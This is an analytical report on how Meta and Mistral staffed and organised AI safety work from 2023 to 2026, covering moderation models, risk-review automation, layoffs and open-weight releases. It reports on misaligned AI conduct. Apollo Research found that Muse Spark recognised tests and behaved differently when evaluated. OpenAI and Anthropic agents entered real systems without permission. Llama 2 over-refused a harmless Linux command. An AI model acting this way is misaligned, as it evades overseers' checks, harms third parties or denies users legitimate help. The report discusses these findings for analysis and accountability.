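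Reports of the team's breakup list only the departments its members moved to. They don't say how many people went to each one, what their new job titles were or how long they stayed, so the only support for the claim that these employees kept working on safety is Meta's own statement.

Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta may have dissolved the team because it wanted its members to contribute more to revenue. He also thought the company might be preparing for new regulation and would need compliance staff more than ethical advice. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester connected the decision to Meta's "year of efficiency". None of the analysts suggested that Meta expected open-source contributors to take over the work.

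A lack of money explains the team's dispersal less well than it explains the earlier layoffs. In October, Meta had reported its most profitable quarter in two years, and The Daily Upside called the decision "elective surgery". Meta's wanting more people on generative AI fits the evidence better, since most of the team moved there.

### Who built Purple Llama?

In December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, a project that gives developers free tools for making AI products safer. The first tools were a test for models and a moderation model, both built mainly by Meta's own employees.

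The test, CyberSecEval, measures how readily a language model writes insecure code or helps with a cyberattack. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues published it in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* on 7 December 2023, nineteen days after the news of the dispersal, and gave a Meta address for correspondence. Work on the test continued, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) counts three CyberSecEval papers by August 2024, each adding new kinds of test.

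Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced the moderation model the same month in *Llama Guard* (2023). A developer gives Llama Guard a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, such as violence or criminal planning. The model labels either the user's message or the AI's reply as safe or unsafe, and lists any categories the text violates. Developers can replace Meta's categories with their own, much as they later could with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

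To train Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a dataset published by Anthropic and used one of Meta's internal models to write replies. Meta's in-house red team then labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses. The project therefore benefited from outside work, but that work came from a rival company that keeps its own models closed.

The Llama Guard paper lists all eleven authors under "GenAI at Meta", the group that had just received most of the Responsible AI team. Meta had promised that the transferred staff would build safety tools, but work on Llama Guard had probably begun well before November. The paper is dated 13 December, less than four weeks after the transfers became public, and the work included labelling the data, training the model and comparing it with its competitors. Some of the authors may have come from the Responsible AI team, but the paper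 gives no employment histories. Llama Guard suggests that the generative AI group already had safety researchers of its own.

The tools also fit Meta's view of how responsibility for safety should be divided. Its guide for Llama 2 users recommended that companies screen all of the model's inputs and outputs, and Llama Guard gave them a free way to do it. Inan and colleagues encouraged other researchers to develop Llama Guard further. Through this project, Meta was doing more safety work internally and also making it easier to leave the final safeguards to others.

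### Applying the three tests

Internal safety effort fell within the Responsible AI team, which lost a large part of its staff and then ceased to exist. Whether it fell across Meta as a whole is unclear. Work on fairness and on explaining Meta's ranking systems probably declined, while the testing of language models probably grew, given the size of the Llama 2 programme and the tools that followed it. Nobody outside the company has the budgets or staff totals needed to calculate the net change or the share of resources that went to safety. That share may well have fallen, because Meta was moving resources into generative AI, but this is a guess.

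Meta's submission to the British government pointed to outsiders as a source of safety about four weeks before the company dispersed the team. Meta was already getting outside help through DEF CON and the reporting channels for Llama 2. But it described outside help as a supplement to its own work, which makes it harder to prove that Meta substituted outsiders for its own team.

No document or testimony shows that Meta dissolved the team because it relied on outsiders to check its models, and most of the indirect evidence points the other way. The team lost its place in the central AI organisation in June 2022, before there was any Llama model for outsiders to inspect. Layoffs across the company and the move into generative AI explain most of what happened next, and companies with closed models were also cutting similar teams. However, Meta did have outside testing under way before it dispersed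 the team, as one would expect if it planned to replace its staff with outsiders.

But outsiders could have taken over very little of this team's work. Meta does not publish the systems that rank Instagram posts, so outsiders can't inspect them the way they can inspect Llama 2 after downloading it.

| Work by the Responsible AI team | Could people with Llama 2's weights do it instead? |
|---|---|
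| Checking Facebook's internal models for bias | No, they have no access to the models |
| Advising product teams on fairness | No, they don't see products in development |
| Explaining how Facebook and Instagram recommend content | Only from the outside, by observing the results |
| Designing impact assessments for AI | Partly, but Meta would have to adopt them |

Meta kept an in-house red team, which labelled the data for Llama Guard, and broke up its Responsible AI team, whose work volunteers mostly could not do. If Meta had been counting on volunteers to replace its employees, it would probably have cut the red-teaming of language models instead. Volunteers could most easily have taken over that work, since anyone with the weights can try to make Llama 2 misbehave.

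## Meta's cuts and safety hiring, 2024 to 2026

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 of the people who review its products for risk, saying automation had reduced the need for them. It is much less clear whether Meta also cut the researchers who make its AI models safe. The only confirmed loss is a group it hired from the startup Virtue AI in June 2026 and let go by early October. Meanwhile, Meta published more about the safety of its models, and it stopped releasing the weights of its leading models but later resumed.

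Meta made two of the cuts within a day of each other in October 2025. One affected its AI researchers and engineers, and the other affected its risk review organisation, whose staff check new products for privacy, integrity and legal problems and do not train models. None of the reasons given for any of these cuts involves outside testers or open weights.

| Date | Staff affected | Number | Reason given | Explanation that fits best |
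|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | General AI researchers, product AI and infrastructure staff | About 600 | Faster decisions | Reorganisation |
| 23 October 2025 | Product risk reviewers | More than 100 | Automation | Automation, plus a wish to launch products sooner |
| Spring 2026 | Staff across the company | About 8,000 dismissed, 7,000 reassigned | Efficiency and savings | Cost-cutting to pay for AI |
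| 2 October 2026 | Security specialists from Virtue AI | Undisclosed | Clashing work styles | Unclear, most likely a failed hire |

### Automated risk review

Meta announced internally in March 2025 that it would automate most of its risk assessments, and it phased in the new system from April, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. Fortune (2025), citing documents obtained by NPR, reported that AI could take over up to 90% of the assessments that people had done.

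Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements. The team itself confirms that it has met those requirements before launch. Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), a local station's copy of the NPR report.

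WBHM's copy of the story, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, includes Meta's reply that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". Both accounts could be accurate if about nine in ten reviews are routine. But the system separates routine projects from risky ones using the answers of a product team, which may overlook a risk or play it down to meet a launch date. So even if Meta carries out as many reviews as before, the process gives more control to the people who want to launch. A former Meta employee objected that "engineers are not privacy experts".

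The job cuts followed about six months later. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told the risk organisation in a memo that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) lists the affected groups as Product Risk Program Manager, Shared Services, and Global Security & Privacy. Protti gave no number, but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, drawing on a New York Times report, gives a figure of more than 100. Most of those dismissed had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would now review "low-risk" updates, with people auditing the results later. People would still review anything with "high or novel risk".

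The order of events supports Protti's explanation, since Meta was using the software before it cut the jobs. Protti also wrote that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable", but the published parts of the memo contain no figures. The later audits should show how often the AI approves something a person would have stopped. Without that number, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company did the same work with fewer people or did less of it.

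Speed was probably a motive too. The Week mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Automation fits that motive, because software that answers at once saves time as well as salaries. But a company that mainly wants speed may tolerate more mistakes than one that mainly wants to save money on routine work.

Community oversight is a poor explanation for this cut. The reviewers look at products before launch, when outsiders can't see them. They also carry out a legal duty that volunteers cannot take over, checking for changes that could violate a 2019 order from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission. That case cost Meta a record $5 billion.

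Meta's decision in January 2025 to replace fact-checkers with Community Notes is more loosely connected. heise online places both changes in a broader realignment that began after Donald Trump's election victory. Meta was handing one kind of checking to its users and another to its own software, so a general wish for fewer human checks may explain them better than confidence in volunteers does.

### The 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs

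Meta created Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 to work towards AI that surpasses human abilities. Four months later it cut about 600 of the division's jobs, roughly one in six, leaving about 3,000 people. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, wrote to staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

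Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* that the cuts affected FAIR (Meta's fundamental AI research lab) and the product AI and AI infrastructure teams. TBD Lab, a new group that works on Meta's large language models, lost nobody and kept hiring.

None of these reports specifies whether the 600 included safety researchers. There is some reason to suspect that the cuts affected people who had once worked on responsible AI. When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, it moved most of the members to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. In May 2025 the company divided its AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which was responsible for Llama. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that nobody lost a job in that change, which was also meant to speed things up. Five months later, Wang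 cut three areas, including product AI and infrastructure.

A member of the old team who stayed at Meta could therefore have passed through three organisational structures in two years and then lost their job while working as an infrastructure engineer. That dismissal would not appear in any count of safety staff, and it might not have reduced safety work if the person had already stopped doing any. But any safety researchers inside TBD Lab kept their jobs, and they would have been closest to Meta's next models.

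Reorganisation explains the cut best. Meta was not short of money, since it had promised $72 billion of AI investment for 2025, and it was hiring in one part of the division while it cut the others. The timing also makes it less likely that Meta was starting to rely on outside volunteers. They would have needed the model weights, and in July, three months before the October cut, Zuckerberg had warned that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened.

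### The spring 2026 layoffs

Meta cut far more deeply the following spring. It dismissed about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 to new roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The company had net income of more than $26 billion in the first three months of the year. But it planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025, and the savings from the cuts helped pay for that.

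No published breakdown shows how many of the 8,000 worked on safety. A cut of this size probably included some risk reviewers or safety specialists, but it is unknown whether more or less than a tenth of them were cut.

Meta transferred thousands of employees to its AI division, which could have lowered the share of the division's staff working on safety even if no safety researcher left. The transfers did not necessarily add to the safety researchers' workload, though. Some of the transferred employees complained to reporters that they spent their time on "mind-numbing" tasks designed to train AI systems.

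Meta also considered replacing many more employees with AI. Under a plan called Project OT, it explored cutting some teams by up to 60%. It then cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents had performed worse than expected, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. Meta therefore did aim to automate jobs, and its managers could overestimate what AI was able to do. Automated risk review may still have worked, since sorting questionnaires is easier than doing a team's whole job, but the failure of Project OT is a good reason to want the error rates that Protti did not give.

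### Safety tools, frameworks and a new team

Meta kept funding model safety work while it cut other staff. It extended CyberSecEval and released new versions of Llama Guard alongside later Llama models. In April 2025 it added LlamaFirewall, a set of filters meant to protect AI agents from attacks such as instructions hidden in a web page.

Meta also began to write down when it would refuse to release a model. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by leading developers. In February 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Framework, which described how it would manage the risks of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

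On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced this with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a model acts on its own in ways people cannot easily stop. Loss of control was new to this version. The company also promised a Safety & Preparedness Report for its advanced models, explaining what it tested, why it decided to release the model and where its tests fell short. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards would apply whether or not it published a model's weights.

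Several reports followed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the first model from Superintelligence Labs, and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model reason together. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July 2026, gives the best evidence about staff. It lists the lab's "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an AI Security Team as its authors.

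So Meta had people working on model safety under those titles nine months after the October 2025 cuts. Meta created Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, so the first team must have taken its present form after that. Meta has not said how many people are on the team, how much computing time they get or whether they can stop a release. Meta may have formed the team from existing employees, in which case creating it did not necessarily add staff.

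### The move away from open weights

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the last leading model whose weights Meta published before it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, a year later. People could use Muse Spark on Meta's website and in its app, and selected developers could try it through a private service.

Meta did not explain the change at the time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model's abilities and safety tests but gives no reason for withholding the weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns as a reason for care over open releases. In August 2026, however, he said that Meta would resume some of them "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. That wording suggests that Meta paused open releases while he rebuilt the organisation.

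There was also a commercial reason. When Meta runs a model itself, it can learn from what people ask and how the model fails. It doesn't get this information from copies that run on other people's computers. Patience notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) that Meta offered developers a discount on a later Muse model in exchange for the right to train on their prompts and the model's replies. Meta may have had all three reasons, and nothing it has published shows which mattered most.

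Whatever the reason, Meta's switch from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark offers a way to test the claim that community oversight replaced the company's own safety work. If Meta had employed fewer safety staff because volunteers could examine its weights, it should have needed more staff once the volunteers lost access, and Muse Spark should have had more internal testing than Llama.

Meta tested Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards, ran thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses, and published more about its decision to release the model. It also said automated systems would monitor how people used the model. For copies of Llama 2, Meta had mostly depended on users and developers to report problems.

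But the monitoring is weak evidence that Meta had been substituting volunteers for safety staff, because Meta could do it only after closing the model. Open weights did shift monitoring to outsiders, but for a technical reason that would have applied even if Meta had doubled its safety staff.

The growth in testing and reporting is hard to interpret because Meta's models were also becoming more capable. In Meta's tests, the first Muse Spark was within safe margins for every severe risk measured. Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards reached the framework's "high risk" threshold, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after concluding that several layers of protection had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Any developer whose model reached that threshold would have had more to test and explain, whether or not it published weights.

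Regulation was also tightening. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. Under the law, those risks include a model evading its developer's control, which may be why Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. Meta published its first framework while its leading models were still open, so the growth in reporting began before Meta closed the weights.

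A company can also report more without doing more safety work, by describing existing tests at greater length, and a legal duty to publish gives it a reason to do so. Measuring how Meta's safety work changed would require the number of safety staff and their computing time for each model from Llama 3 to Muse Spark, adjusted for how dangerous each model could be. Meta has published none of those figures.

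### Outside testers of a closed model

Meta continued to use outside testers when it closed its weights. Before the launch, it gave a nearly finished version of Muse Spark to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. A model that does this may behave worse in ordinary use than in tests.

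Meta's researchers followed up and found early signs that this awareness might change the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. They decided that the finding should not block the release but needed more research. The outsiders' discovery created work for Meta's employees, who had to work out how far the problem affected the company's other results.

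Meta also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a set of safety tests from researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Scale AI is not fully independent of Meta, which invested more than $14 billion in it in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Wang, to run Superintelligence Labs.

When Meta closed its weights, outsiders mainly lost the ability to test its models without permission. Apollo could examine Muse Spark before launch because Meta let it, whereas Llama 2 could also be tested by people Meta would never have invited.

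### Hiring and dismissing the Virtue AI group

Eleven weeks after the Muse Spark launch, Meta appeared to be strengthening its safety staff. On 25 June 2026, Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* that Superintelligence Labs was hiring three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other members of their team. Virtue AI made software that automatically attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, filters what they do while running, and helps companies govern their use. In an internal memo, Meta said the reason was the safety of its increasingly capable agents. Meta did not disclose the terms or how many people it was hiring.

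Meta split the group up instead of keeping it as one safety department. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. This may have put them closer to the people building the models, but the announcement gave them no separate authority over releases.

The arrangement lasted just over three months. On 2 October, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). He blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He also said Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of advanced AI.

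This is the only case in these years where Meta confirmed dismissing people it had hired specifically to make its AI safer. "Clashing work styles" could mean, for example, that the newcomers were slow or that managers disliked being told a product was not ready. If the dispute was over how much caution a release needed, the dismissals would be stronger evidence of Meta's attitude to safety than the small number of employees suggests. Neither side has published enough to establish what the dispute was about.

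Stone's assurance is plausible because Meta already had a preparedness and alignment team, which had published its report on Muse Spark 1.1 in July. But he gave no staff numbers and did not say who would take over the group's work. Safety staffing may have returned to roughly its early June level, or Meta may have hired others since.

Automation is an unlikely explanation. Virtue AI specialised in automated testing, and Meta could have kept its tools and dismissed the people who made them. But Meta did not say it had done this, and the memo announcing the hire mentioned building more capable agents, which would need further work.

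### The return to open weights

The dismissal came while Meta was preparing to publish the weights of a leading model again. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August. Five days later it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It released that version, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October, thirteen days after the news about the Virtue AI staff.

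These dates could be used to argue that Meta substituted community oversight for internal safety staff. Meta hired safety specialists when its leading models were closed and dismissed them shortly before it opened one. The dismissals, the company's praise for openness and the new open model's release all came within two weeks. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes open releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field".

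The rest of the evidence doesn't support the reading that Meta was leaving safety work to volunteers. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry risks of their own. Volunteers could do some of the testing that Virtue AI specialised in, but they could not install filters on the agents that Meta runs for its own users. Meta continued to run such agents after October, so it still needed the filters.

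The reasons suggested for the reopening are also unrelated to safety staff. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, points to competition with Chinese developers and Meta's hope of winning political support. Patience adds that Meta avoids computing costs whenever people run a model on their own hardware. At Meta's scale, that could save far more than the salaries of a small safety team. Meta therefore had a strong financial motive to release open weights, but the savings would come mainly from computing.

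Even with the additional safety training, the open model is less protected than the closed one. Meta's original assessment of Muse Spark relied on filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adding filters around the model in Meta's own products. A downloaded copy lacks the product filters, and its users can weaken the trained refusals. If Muse Spark Open is about as capable as version 1.1, which reached "high risk" before safeguards, its safety depends heavily on how well its remaining protections withstand such changes.

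Meta published detailed results in a model card and said the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework. It had not yet published the full evaluation report, so any criticism of that report would come too late to affect the copies people had already downloaded.

The announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention the review by independent directors that Meta had promised in August. The directors may have reviewed the release privately, or the new arrangement may not yet have been in place. The public has only Meta's own assurance that someone outside the team building the model checked the decision to release it.

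## Mistral's reliance on users for moderation

Mistral, unlike Meta, is not known to have cut any safety staff. The Paris company released its first language model in September 2023 with no filter and hardly any visible safety work, then asked the public to help add safeguards. This request was more direct than earlier ones from Meta, which wanted people to check a model it had already tested, and Stability AI, which wanted help with a filter it had already built. Mistral has since built several safeguards itself, but it mostly lets customers decide whether to use them.

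### What testers found in Mistral 7B

Mistral first published Mistral 7B as a torrent, a file that users copy from one another's computers. Nobody can withdraw a torrent while anyone is still sharing it. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports on 178 questions and answers that Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled, and on 404 Media's own tests. The model gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife, and it discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing.

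The model did refuse some requests. It gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street, but when asked how to beat a wife, it declined and suggested a therapist. Mistral had trained the chat version on public collections of example conversations. Such collections often contain a few refusals, which may explain why the model occasionally refused.

Röttger mainly objected that Mistral had not mentioned safety when it released the model. He concluded that the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish the results. He thought a well-funded company owed the public that information, especially one presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2. Two months earlier, Meta had published the results of safety tests in which more than 350 people attacked Llama 2.

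After Röttger posted his findings, Mistral added a statement to its release page, *Mistral 7B* (2023), describing the chat version as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism". Mistral also invited the community to help make the model "finely respect guardrails", so that people could use it where outputs need moderation.

Mistral made this appeal only after the criticism, so it may have been a reaction to bad publicity and is weak evidence of what the founders were thinking when they decided whom to hire. Their launch manifesto, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (Mistral AI, 2023), is better evidence. In it they called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias", and they opened a GitHub page and a Discord channel partly to promote responsible use. They therefore expected a community to take part from the start.

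But people who want to fight censorship may not want to add guardrails. 404 Media reported that the release won praise from people who want AI to develop as fast as possible and who favour models without restrictions. They were unlikely to volunteer to train a model to refuse requests.

### The optional safety prompt

*Mistral 7B*, the model's technical paper, published in October 2023 by Mistral researchers Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, describes a partial remedy. It is a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message, and it instructs the model to "assist with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. The prompt does not change the weights, so whoever runs the model has to add it and can leave it out.

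With the prompt switched on, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in the researchers' test. Jiang and colleagues do not say where those requests came from. If volunteers supplied them, the community had given Mistral some of the help it asked for, though Mistral's employees still wrote the prompt and ran the test. The perfect score is also limited evidence of safety because the list of requests was fixed. Meta's testers, by contrast, attacked each new version of Llama 2 again and could change tactics when a trick stopped working.

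The researchers also measured how much the prompt reduced the model's usefulness, using MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's answers out of ten. The model scored 6.84 with no prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and 6.38 with the one Meta had written for Llama 2, so Mistral's prompt lowered the score by a little over half as much as Meta's.

In the paper's example of such a loss, Llama 2 was asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. With Meta's safety prompt on, it refused and said it is wrong to harm processes intentionally. Mistral's model gave the right command with its own safety prompt on, and both models answered correctly without their prompts. This is a fair argument for letting developers choose their own safeguards, because a programming tool and a chatbot for children need different rules. An optional prompt does not help with deliberate misuse, however,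 since a person who wants harmful answers will leave it off.

Jiang and colleagues also used the model as its own moderator. They asked it to label a message as acceptable or as one of three kinds of problem:

- illegal activity;
- hateful, harassing or violent content;
- unqualified advice, for example on medicine or law.

On a dataset Mistral compiled, 99.4% of the messages the model labelled acceptable were acceptable, and it correctly labelled 95.6% of all acceptable messages. If the dataset held equal numbers of acceptable and harmful messages, as the researchers' word "balanced" suggests, the model let through about six in every 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 44 in every 1,000 harmless ones. Mistral's own staff had produced two basic safeguards within weeks of the company asking for help.

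### Mensch on who should make AI safe

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, defended the lack of moderation a week after the release. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write ordinary software or malware. In his view, the safest method is to build a model that can answer anything and then tell it what to refuse. He placed responsibility for safe distribution with "the application maker", but accepted that companies like Mistral should provide tools to help.

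That November he used the same comparison to oppose European Union rules for AI models themselves. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, he argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C programming language, so they should regulate how people use models. In May 2024 he told TIME that he saw no risk in publishing models openly, saying "I only see benefits."

Mensch was describing the responsibility of deployers, which is different from community oversight, although Mistral argued for both within about a week. A bank that builds a chatbot on Mistral 7B can add the safety prompt, but it has no duty to look for flaws on anyone else's behalf.

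Making application makers responsible for safety protects nobody from a person who downloads the model to plan a crime, because he is the application maker. Mensch could answer that the law punishes criminals who use AI just as it punishes those who write malware. But punishment comes after the harm, and only if the police find the culprit.

The Future of Life Institute had a different objection to leaving safety to product developers. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, it accepted that these developers must reduce the risks of their particular products, but argued that they cannot undo choices made when the model was built. For instance, a model trained on biased data will produce more discriminatory output whatever the product developer does. The institute wanted model suppliers to govern their training data and test their systems for security.

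The comparison with a programming language is weakest here, because C contains no information about poisons, whereas a language model may have learned a good deal about them from data its developer chose. Mensch's approach works best for problems that a business can fix afterwards, such as a rude chatbot. It works much less well for dangerous knowledge in the weights, because the person who wants that knowledge decides which safeguards to run.

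### The moderation tools Mistral built later

Mistral released the tools Mensch had promised, though its first dedicated moderation service came more than a year after Mistral 7B. The tools differ in how much they help someone who runs a downloaded model.

| Date | Tool | What a business must do | Use with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Safety prompt | Add the text | Yes |
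| November 2024 | Moderation service | Send messages to Mistral and act on the scores | Yes, but the messages go to Mistral |
| 2026 | Custom guardrails | Choose categories and thresholds | No, they work on requests to Mistral's service |
| August 2026 | Shieldstral | Write a policy and run a second model | Yes |

Mistral said in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) that it already used the moderation service for its chatbot, Le Chat. It trained the underlying model on eleven languages in particular, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The model classifies the last message in a conversation using the earlier messages as context. For example, "How many should I take?" is alarming if the user has just mentioned suicide but harmless if they were asking about vitamins.

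Mistral AI's documentation for its Mistral Moderation 2411 model lists nine categories: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, personal information, and advice on health, finance and law.

Le Chat helps to explain why Mistral did more safety work than in 2023. When Mistral runs a public chatbot, it is the application maker, so by Mensch's rule it is responsible for safety. The company could therefore add moderation without changing its view of who is responsible. As part of its commitments against child abuse material, Mistral also promised to assess the models it hosts, for example by red-teaming or releasing them in phases, and to give users ways to report problems.

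The 2026 version of the moderation model has eleven categories. Mistral split "dangerous and criminal" in two and added jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. According to Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, customers can now attach guardrails to the requests they send to Mistral's models. If a customer sets the self-harm threshold to 0.1 and a message scores 0.3, Mistral's service blocks the message before it reaches the model. A threshold of 1 switches a category off. These guardrails check only what goes into the model, so a customer who wants to screen the model's answers must send them to the moderation service separately.

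In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a moderation model that anyone can download. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that a business writes its rule as a question, such as whether a message promotes physical violence, and submits it with the text or image it wants judged. The model turns the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score. A business can change the question without retraining the model, much as it can change the policy it gives to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

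To teach Shieldstral to apply unfamiliar rules, Mistral's researchers made sets of similar policies and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one policy but not a closely related one. They also combined public safety datasets, converting their different labels into one format. Shieldstral therefore used outsiders' work, but Mistral's employees had to standardise it and produce the data it lacked.

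Mistral says Shieldstral matches models up to seven times its size on text safety. The technical paper claims only three times on standard tests, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. The article also names Mistral co-founder Guillaume Lample as one of the paper's authors. At least one senior person therefore worked on safety, though the author list does not show whether anyone does so full-time. The general invitation to apply for jobs at the end of Mistral's announcement did not mention safety posts.

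Mistral still hoped to see "what the community builds on top" of Shieldstral. In 2023 it had asked the community to help make a model follow guardrails, but by 2026 it was supplying a finished tool and asking businesses to write their own rules for it.

### The staged release of Large 4

Mistral released its largest model much more cautiously than its first. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview of the trillion-parameter Large 4 through its own service. It promised the weights by the end of the month, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported their release on 29 October.

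During those three weeks, Mistral could still correct the model before anyone had a copy. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* describes red-teaming during the preview with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities". These testers had a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities, which showed them more of what an attacker might do with the weights. Three weeks is little time to find a serious flaw, retrain the model and test it again. But outside testing before a release can protect every later user, which was impossible with the Mistral 7B torrent.

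In 2023 Mistral appealed to anyone willing to help, but for the most sensitive tests of Large 4 it chose the outside testers itself, as Meta did when it gave Apollo Research early access to Muse Spark. Members of the public could try the preview and post comments on social media.

On a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software vulnerability, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Mistral presents Large 4's willingness as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. This raises the same issue as the Linux example, but the stakes are much higher because a model that can reproduce a vulnerability for a defender can also do it for an attacker.

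Mistral announced the red-teaming while it was still under way, so the company had no final results to report yet. It promised to publish more about the model's architecture, benchmark scores and training methods before releasing the weights, but did not list the red-teaming results. Outsiders would need those results to judge whether the testers found anything serious and whether Mistral changed the model in response.

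European regulators may know more. Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and as of January 2026 Meta had declined to, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires companies to manage four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that companies must also write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by its release. If the chapter applies to Large 4, Mistral owed the office a report in October, though the public might not see it.

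The European Commission was due to gain the power to demand information, inspect models or order recalls from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That was two months before the preview. A recall would have been effective during those three weeks in October, but much less so after the weights were released.

### Mensch's attack on his rivals

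A week before the preview, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the events behind the remark. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission that month. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into real organisations' systems.

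These incidents support part of his charge, because both companies kept their models closed and still failed to contain their own agents. But the day before he spoke, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. OpenAI probably would have released it if the company had only wanted cover for negligence.

Mensch proposed containing agents, and he said Mistral gives the businesses it works with systems for monitoring their agents. This leaves deployers responsible for safety but gives them better tools. Monitoring could prevent accidents at companies that want to avoid them, but a criminal with the model weights would not install it. Mistral had no plans to slow its development of advanced models.

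He also has a commercial reason to distrust his rivals' warnings. According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), in June he had called them "fear marketing" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up. Those companies may well benefit from strict rules, and Mistral benefits from loose ones, but these interests don't determine how dangerous the models are.

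Mistral's better argument is that open models allow inspection. In its 2023 manifesto, it wrote that public institutions and private companies could audit them for flaws. Röttger's test of Mistral 7B was such an audit, and it revealed problems within days. But he found them by asking questions and reading the answers, which outsiders can also do with a closed chatbot. Weights are more useful to researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

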